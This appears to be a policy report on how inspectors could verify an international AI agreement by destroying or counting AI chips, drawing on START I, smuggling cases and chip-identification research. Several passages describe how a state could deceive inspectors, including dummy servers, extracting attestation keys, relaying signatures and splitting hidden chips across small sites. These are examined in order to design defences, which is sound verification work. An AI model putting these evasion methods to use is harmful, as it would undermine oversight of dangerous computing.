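Scher and colleagues present the case for destruction as an objection to their own plan. If AI chips still exist, a country that breaks the agreement may be able to build a dangerous system before others can stop it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and complete a training run a thousand times larger in about four months. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, other countries might have a decade to respond.

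They answer that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the agreement, would be enough to prevent this. That is plausible for a country that fears being caught, but a powerful state might openly suspend the agreement, as Russia did with New START, and accept the consequences. If the agreement relied on monitoring, the owner would then regain full use of its chips, whereas suspending a treaty could not have restored the destroyed RT-23s.

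One reason to monitor the use of chips rather than destroy them is to preserve the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing models, and they regard access to chips as a reason for countries to join the agreement. Members could keep and buy chips under supervision, while countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy them. Compulsory destruction would remove much of that incentive, so governments might refuse to join or hide more of their chips.

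*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, argues that states could eventually check what large numbers of chips were doing without taking them away. It considers agreements covering thousands of chips used for several months. Inspectors could use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure the chips' electricity use. They could also use whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each of these six methods could in principle verify compliance by itself, so if one failed, another could make up for it.

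Such checks would allow more precise rules than a ban on hardware. For example, a government could require tests, before a developer releases a model widely, of whether it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Baker and colleagues also suggest that monitoring could replace some of the sweeping American restrictions on chip exports. Companies could then sell chips to more countries while the United States checked that buyers were not using them for prohibited military work.

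But much of the necessary equipment does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews sooner, but how well these worked would depend on how many people were hiding a violation and how loyal they were. Monitoring might also require retiring some chips. The devices that intercept data could be added to existing chips, but chips with weak internal security might have to be replaced before inspectors could rely on their built-in features.

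The strongest reason to reconsider monitored use is that running existing models may no longer be relatively harmless. Scher and colleagues wrote that inspectors could detect new training much more easily than dangerous inference, such as using a model to do AI research. They were less worried about inference because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Reason reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

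Slower connections between chips would do little to prevent this, since a model can help with research without further training. Inspectors would have to know what the model was working on, which its owner would want to keep secret. If they could not find out, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off. The chips would then have to be stored unused or destroyed. Either way, most of the benefits that justify monitored use would be gone, and if the chips were stored, the owner could still restart them quickly.

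## Could inspectors confirm that AI chips had been destroyed?

Inspectors could confirm the destruction of AI chips much as START I inspectors confirmed the destruction of RT-23 missiles, by identifying each item, watching workers destroy it and signing a report. Identifying the chips would be the hard part, because nobody can tell by looking whether a board carries a working chip, a dead one or an imitation. No government is publicly known to have destroyed a large stock of AI chips in front of foreign inspectors, so the best guides to a procedure are START I, recent research on identifying chips, and an American smuggling case in which the accused allegedly prepared fakes for inspectors.

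### Notice, removal and counting

START I's 30-day notice would be easy to apply to AI chips. The owner would announce where and when the chips would be destroyed and list the identifier of each one. But the notice would also give a cheating owner time to prepare. Swapping a 104-tonne missile for a dummy is slow and hard to hide, whereas a crew could swap thousands of chips inside a building within days. Inspectors would therefore need cameras and seals on the racks before the notice period began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the owner let them in.

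Next the owner would remove the parts it was entitled to keep, just as a missile's owner could keep the warheads and guidance electronics. The most sensitive parts of an AI server are the storage drives, which may hold model weights and customers' data, and the owner could keep those. The memory beside the processor loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The owner would also want to wipe the small management computer on the server board, which has its own memory and network connection. After that, an inspector could learn little from the chip beyond its design, which the manufacturer sells commercially. A warhead's secrets can't be removed so easily, because they lie in its shape and materials.

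Under the treaty, removal came before identification, but that order would fail for chips. Inspectors could still recognise a missile after workers had separated its stages, whereas a chip can't run a test without a server to power and cool it. Inspectors would therefore have to test the chips, using their own clean drive, before workers stripped the server. The owner could keep the power supplies, cooling equipment and ordinary processors. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors of training runs to take data or storage devices out of the building, and the same rule would make sense here.

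START I sometimes required the owner to take a missile out of its canister so that inspectors could identify it. A chip's owner could similarly unscrew the metal heat sink covering it to show the markings underneath. Counting the chips would be simple, but identifying them would be harder, because chips of very different performance can look alike and anyone with the right equipment can print a marking.

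### The dummy servers

In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three people linked to an American server manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to the indictment, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which contained restricted Nvidia chips. The company allegedly sent large numbers of the servers to China in secret.

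The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers. The accused allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, some of them for an audit in August 2025. They later reused some for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that visit, prosecutors say, two men used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them between boxes and dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded the men.

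One of the two, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The manufacturer's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

A government could deceive inspectors much better than these private smugglers did with a hair dryer, for example by putting worthless electronics under genuine heat sinks. The case suggests that an inspector who only counts servers and reads stickers learns little more than the owner's paperwork already shows.

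START I had a milder form of the same weakness, since most RT-23 missiles carried their identifying number only on the canister. But what came out of the canister was large and full of fuel, and inspectors watched workers burn it or cut it up. Watching a press crush chips would be a weaker check, because a fake chip leaves much the same debris as a real one.

Inspectors should still record serial numbers, so that they could check them for duplicates and compare them with the owner's register and the manufacturer's sales records. An owner who put a real chip's number on a fake could never again show inspectors the real chip under that number. But inspectors would have to switch on the item presented to them to find out whether it was the chip listed in the register.

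### Keys held in the chip

An inspector can check the identity of a recent Nvidia chip cryptographically. Nvidia burns a secret number, called a private key, into each chip at the factory and states that it never exposes this key to software. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its key, and then checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. A recording of an earlier exchange would fail this check because the random number changes every time. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this process, called attestation, for the chip families that include the H100 and its successors. Attestation can also show whether the chip is running approved software.

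Nvidia designed the system to protect customers who rent computers from someone else. Nvidia's paper lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats the system does not cover. A government that owned the chips could take them apart in its own laboratory. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the government might extract keys with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. It could then put a key in a dummy chip and keep the real one.

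This attack is more worrying for remote checks than for witnessed destruction. Scher and Thiergart consider a system in which chips report their own location over a network. An owner who stole a chip's key could fake that chip's location indefinitely. In a destruction programme, the owner gains only if the chip still works after the attack, so a cheap method that leaves chips intact would be much more dangerous than one that ruins them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that other researchers have already broken Nvidia's protections at low cost.

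An owner might be able to fool inspectors without extracting the key. A dummy chip could pass the inspector's random number over a hidden connection to the real chip in another building and return the real chip's signature. Inspectors could prevent this by testing the chip on their own equipment, in a shielded room with no network.

Inspectors would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would rely on certificates from Nvidia, an American company, and might suspect that Nvidia had given the US government extra keys for fake chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security problems with methods that rely on features built into chips.

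Genuine chips can fail the check too. On some chips of the H100's generation, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off part of it. Nvidia says in an advisory that this changes the measurements used in attestation, so a repaired chip may fail with some software versions even though it works normally. Inspectors therefore could not treat every failure as evidence of cheating and would need another way to settle doubtful cases.

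### Timed calculations

Inspectors could also give the chip a calculation that only a fast processor can finish in time. Monfared and colleagues studied several such tests for estimating remotely whether a chip was busy. The most relevant uses matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90 per cent of the arithmetic in large language models.

An inspector could load two square tables of random numbers, each with 16,384 rows, and have the chip multiply them. This takes 2 × 16,384³ operations, or about 8.8 trillion, which an H100 running at its full rated speed would finish in about nine thousandths of a second. Ten thousand of these multiplications would take an H100 at least a minute and a half, and a cheap graphics card with a tenth of the speed at least 15 minutes. Real chips fall short of their rated speed, so inspectors would set the time limit by running the test on a chip they trusted.

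The inspector can check the answers on a laptop. If the chip gives C as the product of A and B, the inspector picks a random column of numbers, x, and compares C times x with A times (B times x). A wrong answer will almost certainly give a mismatch. The check takes about 1.6 billion operations, some 5,000 times fewer than the multiplication. The inspector could also fill the chip's memory with data and time how quickly the chip reads it back, which would expose a board with a smaller amount of fast memory than the register listed.

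Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators rather than proof, largely because they assume that the owner controls both the chip and the computer around it. Most of the tricks that worry them would be much harder if inspectors tested the chips on their own equipment. Inspectors would still have to test all eight chips in a server at the same time, because otherwise one genuine chip could do the work of the others.

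A timed test measures speed and can't tell one H100 from another. This is a smaller problem for an agreement about computing power, because if a chip performs like an H100 in the test and goes straight into the crusher, its owner has lost an H100's worth of computing power, even if the chip was mislabeled. Inspectors then need the serial number and the key mainly to close the right entry in the register.

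Dead chips are harder to check than working ones because they can't run a test or sign anything. Under the draft agreement, a broken chip counts as a working one until someone certifies its destruction, so every large batch would include some broken chips. A cheating owner could buy scrap chips abroad, present them as its own failures and keep the same number of working ones. To guard against this, inspectors could require owners to report failures in each 90-day update of the register. A sudden increase in broken chips just before the destruction date would then look suspicious. Inspectors could also cut open a random selection of the dead chips and examine the silicon. The owner would lose nothing, since those chips would be crushed anyway. Comparing a chip's circuits in detail with its official design is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved research problem.

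### Fingerprints from manufacturing flaws

No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and Tee and Happel used the differences to identify individual chips without a secret key. Their program makes the many small processors inside a chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which parts of the chip participate and how long each one waits. Changing the seed each time prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

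They rented 24 Nvidia H200s, which are closely related to the H100, from a cloud company and ran the program 480 times. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. They stored eight of every ten runs as reference records and tried to match the other two to them. With a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match of two runs, they identified the right chip every time, though with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5 per cent.

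Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling 100,000 apart, and Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers would require more fingerprints from each chip. They also did not establish whether a fingerprint survives transport, years of use or a change of temperature. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) does report that a timing fingerprint hardly changed while the chip was at full load with most of its memory in use. But the experiment used only two chips, of different models, so it did not show that the method could tell apart two chips of the same model.

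The main practical obstacle is that someone must record the fingerprint beforehand. Tee and Happel propose doing this before the manufacturer sells the chip, which is no longer possible for chips already in data centres. Inspectors could instead take fingerprints when the owner first declared its stock, and run a timed test the same day to confirm that the chips were real. When a chip reached the crusher, perhaps years later, a matching fingerprint would show that it was the same one. Proposals for tracking warheads to dismantlement use tags and seals for the same purpose, but a fingerprint is part of the silicon, so it can't be peeled off with heat as some seals can.

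### What workers would have to destroy

Rules for destroying AI chips would need an equivalent of START I's ban on cutting railcars at their assembly joints, because an AI server has many such joints. Many H100s sit on modules that plug into a larger board, so workers could saw the board in half and leave every chip intact.

The processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, matters most. It measures about 8 square centimetres on an H100. Destroying only the circuit board around it would not be enough, because technicians can move a processor to a new board. Workshops in China have done this with Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards, using boards with twice the memory so that customers could use the cards for AI.

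The stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the die in the same package, each attached by thousands of tiny connections that make it difficult to remove without damage. But this memory is scarce enough to limit the production of new AI chips, so a state with good packaging engineers might find it worth salvaging. The simplest rule would be to destroy the whole package, die and memory together. The board is less critical, but an owner who had hidden some chips could use spare boards to run them, so shredding the boards too would be safer. The fragments could still go to a smelter for their copper and gold.

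Existing government standards for destroying electronics are designed to protect data. The current American guideline is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a device as sanitised once recovering its data would take more than a specified amount of effort. A chip could meet that standard and still work as well as before, so sanitisation would protect the owner's secrets but would not count as destruction under an agreement on chips.

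NIST (2025) also omits most of the detail on particular techniques that was in the 2014 edition it replaced. It instead refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, to National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, or to a standard their own organisation has approved. The main exception is cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key.

The NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026) covers the destruction of storage devices, including solid-state drives, which keep data in silicon chips. The 2020 edition called for grinding these drives into particles of about 2 millimetres, which would break the die of an H100 into about 200 pieces. Processors do not need to be ground this finely, because a cracked processor is almost certainly useless, whereas a fragment of a memory chip may still hold readable data. But machines that meet the standard are already on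 the market, and inspectors can easily check small particles. Bending a chip package in a press might leave the die whole under its cover.

An agreement would still have to adopt its own rule, because a data standard does not cover whether an owner may keep the memory or the board. The rule should also specify where the chips may be destroyed. Missiles like the RT-23 had to go to listed facilities, but a truck could bring a shredder to the data centre, so inspectors would not have to guard the chips in transit.

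### The signed report

Under START I, each inspected elimination ended with a joint report, and the same practice could be used for chips with little change. The draft agreement provides for a similar document, a destruction certificate that goes to its technical body. For chips, the certificate should list every identifier and test result, including failures, so that another team could check the totals later.

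Chips allow one improvement on the treaty, because the manufacturer could publish a list of destroyed chips' keys and cancel their certificates. If one of those keys later produced a signature, someone had either kept the chip or copied its key, and in either case the report was wrong. This would catch only chips connected to a system that checks certificates, and a secret data centre would avoid connecting them.

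### A batch of 100,000 chips

Suppose a country agrees to destroy 100,000 H100s and inspectors can fully bench-test only some of them. If a fraction *f* of the chips are fake, each randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − *f* of being genuine. The chance that all *n* chips in the sample are genuine is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips in a batch are fakes, inspectors who test 300 have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If 0.1 per cent are fakes, they need to test about 3,000 for the same chance. In general, a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about three divided by the fraction of fakes. The size of the batch hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

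The right sample size therefore depends on how many hidden chips would be dangerous. The draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s. The table shows how long the chips the owner kept would take to reach 10²⁴ operations if they ran nonstop at full speed.

| Fakes in the batch | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Time for the hidden H100s to reach 10²⁴ operations |
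|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | about 300 | 12 days |
| 100 (0.1%) | about 3,000 | 4 months |
| 17 (0.017%) | about 16,000 | nearly 2 years |

A sample of 300 would be too small for an agreement with such strict limits, since an owner could replace several hundred chips and have a fair chance of escaping notice. A sample of 3,000 seems more sensible. Detecting the replacement of as few as 17 chips would require testing a sixth of the batch, and a cluster of 17 chips would be too slow to be of much use.

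The inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves, after the owner had presented the whole batch. They should also pick chips individually from across all 12,500 eight-chip servers. If they instead tested all 3,000 chips in 375 servers, an owner who had put all 100 fakes into 13 servers would have about a two-in-three chance of avoiding detection.

The formula assumes a perfect test. If the test detected only nine in ten fakes, inspectors would have to sample about 3,300 chips instead of 3,000. False alarms would be a bigger problem. At the 98.8 per cent accuracy that Tee and Happel achieved with single runs, about 36 genuine chips in a sample of 3,000 would fail to match their own records. Inspectors would have to repeat those tests before accusing anyone.

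Suppose a bench test takes an hour, including setting up the server, and the inspectors have 20 benches. Working eight-hour days, they could test 3,000 chips in 19 days. Five shredders, each taking a chip every 30 seconds, would destroy the whole batch in 21 days. The team would need about 25 inspectors: two at each shredder, one for every two benches, and a few more to watch the seals and cameras. If removing a chip from its server took five minutes, the owner would need about 50 technicians working full time to keep the shredders supplied.

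On the day they arrived, inspectors could also run a short test on every chip in its rack. Thousands of chips can run the program at once, so the calculations would take minutes. The owner could try to falsify the results, which would pass through its servers and network, but it would also have to defeat the bench tests, which would give inspectors an independent check on a random selection of chips.

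The batch of 100,000 H100s would have cost about $3.1 billion new at mid-2025 prices. Used H100s probably sell for less in late 2026, and the same number of the newest chips would cost more. Even at $2,000 a day for each inspector, a team of 25 would cost just over $1 million for the 21 days, less than 0.05% of the chips' value. A government that had agreed to give up billions of dollars' worth of hardware would have little reason to save money by checking a smaller sample.

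The time estimates will remain guesses until somebody tries the procedure. Data centres discard broken and outdated chips anyway, so two governments could rehearse all of it on a few thousand of them, with one side secretly adding fakes for the other to find.

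## How would anyone know that no chips were held back?

A country could destroy every chip on its list and keep another 50,000 that it never listed. Inspectors could accurately report that the listed chips were genuine and had been destroyed, but they would not know whether the list was complete. To detect the unlisted 50,000, they would need to know how many chips the country should have, based on records it does not control.

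### How START I checked the opening list

START I began with a baseline declaration, in which each side listed its missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations. In the treaty's first months, inspectors visited declared sites to check the list, under rules in the US Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. They kept making short-notice visits for as long as the treaty lasted. A team could give as little as 16 hours' notice of its arrival and name the base after it had landed.

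That made it risky to keep an extra missile at a declared base, but not much riskier to keep one elsewhere. Satellites could probably find an undeclared silo, but a missile that travels by road or rail can be hidden in a large shed. The treaty therefore let each side count the other's mobile missiles as they left the factory.

The American monitors came from the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency, which later became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* explains that they began START monitoring in January 1995 at Pavlohrad in Ukraine and at Votkinsk in Russia, where American monitors were already stationed under the INF Treaty. Up to 30 people worked there around the clock, in rotations of 3 to 18 weeks. They could measure every vehicle that left and look inside any large enough to hold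 a missile. They also measured each missile canister and recorded the unique identifier on every new SS-25 and SS-27. If they logged 20 new missiles in six months, Russia's next list had to account for all 20.

Monitoring at Pavlohrad ended on 31 May 1995, after less than five months. The plant had stopped assembling RT-23s more than three years before the monitors arrived. They could confirm that no new RT-23s were coming out, but they could not learn from watching the gate how many had left in earlier years. The United States had to rely on the Soviet declaration, inspections and its own intelligence for that number. After the monitors left, the United States kept the right to carry out "suspect-site" inspections at Pavlohrad to look for secret missile assembly.

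Inspectors who began counting AI chips at the factory today would face the same problem as the monitors at Pavlohrad, because companies have already sold tens of millions of chips.

### How many AI chips exist

No government publishes a register of AI chips. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates them from company accounts, prices and news reports. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total computing power of these chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents too, since the many chips weaker than an H100 roughly offset the newer, stronger ones.

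The stock has grown quickly since then. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales in the last quarter of 2025, gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total, which implies about 4.5 million for all the companies it covers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would have shipped another 22 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, taking the total past 40 million. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter. If Google still had the 22 per cent share it had in late 2025, the whole industry shipped about 9 million that quarter, in line with that growth rate.

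Other estimates are much lower. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress forecast that American production in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s at 8-bit precision, so the forecast comes to about 17 million H100-equivalents, around half of what Epoch AI's trend implies for worldwide sales that year. Different methods of calculating chip equivalence may explain part of the gap.

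Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90 per cent ranges that span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing products and has disclosed some totals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell-generation chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 2.54 million from revenue and prices, about 15 per cent below Huang's figure.

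Ordinary bookkeeping mistakes also matter at this scale. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a category for other owners. Although nobody had hidden anything, the correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, around 5 per cent of the world total.

Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. This hardly affects an estimate of a fast-growing stock, but it would matter to inspectors, who would have to decide whether a missing chip from 2022 was in a landfill or in a secret data centre.

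### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world stock and a third of China's AI computing power. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

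Epoch AI combined two methods to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the alleged cases of diversion, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest was the Super Micro case, in which the accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that investigators had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, which gave a central estimate of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each handled, which gave 700,000. Combining the two sets of simulations gave 660,000.

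The second method depends on thin evidence. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Both methods are still useful because they rely on different evidence. Sellers may exaggerate their stock to attract customers, but this would not affect the first method, which uses American court records.

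Mismatches in customs figures are another clue. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The Chinese government could submit a false list without meaning to, because it may not know where all the restricted chips in the country are. Selling these chips is legal inside China, but their owners have good reason to hide them from American investigators. An agreement could offer the owners an amnesty if they declared their chips by a fixed date. Inspectors would still have to decide whether chips that appeared later were evidence of state cheating or of smuggling that the state had missed.

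### What outsiders can count

The most promising places to count chips are the factories of TSMC and of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Monitors there could do the job of the team at Votkinsk, recording each chip's serial number and first buyer. China's Huawei has a separate supply chain, which produced about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, so China would have to admit monitors to its factories too.

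Inspectors could check the processor count against the supply of memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a comparison between the industry's supply of components and the amount that estimated chip sales would have used. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so 10 million H100s contain 800 million gigabytes. If the memory companies had delivered 840 million for those chips, the extra 40 million would be enough for 500,000 undeclared H100s. But the same memory would fill only about 280,000 H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, and some would have gone into faulty chips that the factory scrapped. A surplus would therefore give inspectors a reason to look further, but they could not use it to calculate the exact number of undeclared chips.

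Sales records become more useful when someone compares them with the chips on site. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors after its founding in 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI considers it possible that none did. Finding the gap required both the sales records and the site visits.

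Paperwork is weaker evidence. In March 2026 American authorities arrested three people accused of ordering 750 servers worth about $170 million and falsely certifying that the servers were not going to China, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. An agreement that relied on buyers' declarations would be vulnerable to similar false statements.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that analysts can recognise the main halls, rows of backup generators, electrical substations and the large round fans of cooling towers in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. A large hall surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. The report finds that analysts can also use images to correct misleading company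 announcements about construction progress.

Satellites can't see the chips themselves, and analysts who estimate a site's computing power from the size of its cooling equipment have to guess which chip model is inside. Some sites also put cooling machinery or substations indoors, where satellites can't see them.

In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The rest was not necessarily secret, because researchers find sites through news reports, permits and earlier databases, and examining each one takes time. Governments could cover more by using military satellites and electricity companies' records.

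### What these counts miss

The Federation of American Scientists' method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a 50-megawatt site could run around 36,000 of them. A smaller data centre in an ordinary city building could therefore hold thousands of chips without looking unusual from above. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100s outside a monitored site. These need only about 22 kilowatts, roughly what 18 American homes use on average.

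Chips in transit are another gap. They have left the factory, where monitors could count them, but have not reached a data centre, where inspectors could check them. If companies ship 9 million H100-equivalents in a quarter and each takes a month to install, about 3 million are shipped but not yet installed at any time. The draft agreement would require advance notice of each transfer, so inspectors would know when to expect a delivery and would notice if it never arrived, though possibly weeks after someone had diverted it.

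Renting poses a different problem, because every chip stays at its registered location. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are available for commercial rent. A country could destroy all its own chips in front of inspectors and continue its work on rented chips abroad. Epoch AI leaves such use out of its smuggling estimate because American export rules had generally permitted it.

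The United States has begun to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that, since 19 November 2026, these chips have needed a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to one country's companies and protects American interests. An international agreement would need a broader rule, such as requiring every cloud company to report its largest customers, including the real owners of any shell companies. Otherwise, inspectors could know where every chip was without knowing which country was using it.

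### Combining several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks. Inspectors must account for all the computing at known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a scattered collection of chips large enough to break the rules. Their six overlapping methods would catch different kinds of cheating and take different amounts of time to prepare.

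*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after roughly five years of serious effort. States would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse the results without exposing secrets. The table combines this estimate with Baker and colleagues' assessment of each layer.

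| Layer | Cheating it should catch | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Forbidden work on declared chips | Up to five years, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Work that differs from the owner's report | Up to five years, though some versions could be added to existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the owner left out of its report | Up to five years, including making the sensors |
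| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation, including hidden sites | Little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation that staff cannot conceal consistently | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Agencies can start without an agreement |

The first three layers rely on equipment in or around chips that inspectors already know about, so they could expose a hidden stock only indirectly. For example, if a government were using a new model and no declared chip had a record of training it, inspectors could conclude that the training had happened elsewhere.

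Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could lead inspectors to the hidden site. The chance of this depends heavily on how many people know about the site. Suppose each of them has one chance in a thousand of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 2,000 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If only 50 know, it is about 5 per cent. A government could lower these odds further by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

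A tip is of little use unless inspectors can act on it, so an AI agreement would need its own suspect-site inspections, with the right to enter unlisted buildings. Governments may resist this more strongly than they resisted inspections of missile plants, because almost any building with a good electricity supply could hold AI chips.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. Either development would make small hidden sites more dangerous. Harack and colleagues' favourable five-year verdict concerns work done in data centres, and monitoring hardware can only be installed in data centres that inspectors have found. Inspectors would still need evidence from factory records,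 staff and intelligence that the list of data centres was complete.

### What a 5 per cent error could hide

If a country declared 10 million H100s and inspectors' best independent count were accurate to within 5 per cent, the country could hold 500,000 more than it declared without clearly contradicting the count. At full speed, those extra chips could together reach the draft agreement's prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations in 34 minutes, and complete a training run a thousand times larger in about 23 days.

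A single data centre holding 500,000 H100s would need about 700 megawatts and would be among the largest AI data centres in the world, so satellite images would almost certainly show it. If the chips were divided among 100 buildings, each building would need about 7 megawatts, far below the size that analysts can readily identify. But dividing the chips would make training slower and less efficient, and many more people would know about them.

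An incomplete list of chips is a much bigger danger than fake chips at the shredder. If one chip in a thousand were fake, checking a random sample of 3,000 would probably expose the cheating. In a stock of 10 million, one in a thousand is 10,000 chips, while a 5 per cent error in the opening count could hide 500,000.

No estimate based on revenue or electricity could be accurate enough to rule out one extra cluster of 16 chips among 10 million, because that would require an error below 0.0002 per cent. But chips have serial numbers, so manufacturers' records could identify the particular chips that an owner has to account for. Honest owners would be unable to account for some of them. If they had thrown away 1 per cent of the 10 million without keeping records, inspectors would be looking for 100,000 chips that no longer existed.

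Governments could make the task easier by requiring manufacturers to record every chip and its buyer now, before anyone negotiates a treaty. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so chips sold before 2025 made up only a third of the total by the end of that year. If the stock keeps growing quickly, a register started today would soon cover most of the world's computing power. The older, unrecorded chips would matter again only if countries destroyed the newer ones.

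### How falling costs help a cheat

A hidden stock also becomes more useful as developers find ways to get the same result with less computing. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a country hides one chip in a hundred and destroys the rest. If the hidden chips became 13 times as productive each year, they would match what the full stock could originally do after about 1.8 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 13).

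This is probably too fast for a hidden stock, because part of the fall in cost comes from newer chips, which the cheat would not have. Epoch AI finds that chips' performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, which is roughly a 1.3-fold improvement a year. Without that improvement, the 13-fold fall becomes about 10-fold, and the hidden chips need 2 years. Lower profit margins can also reduce the price of using a model without making any chip more productive.

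A bigger objection is that the figure measures the cost of running models, not of training them. Developers often make a cheap model by training it on the outputs of a much larger one, and the cost per question excludes what they spent on the larger model. The rate of decline also varies with the task and the level of performance, and Epoch AI has found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

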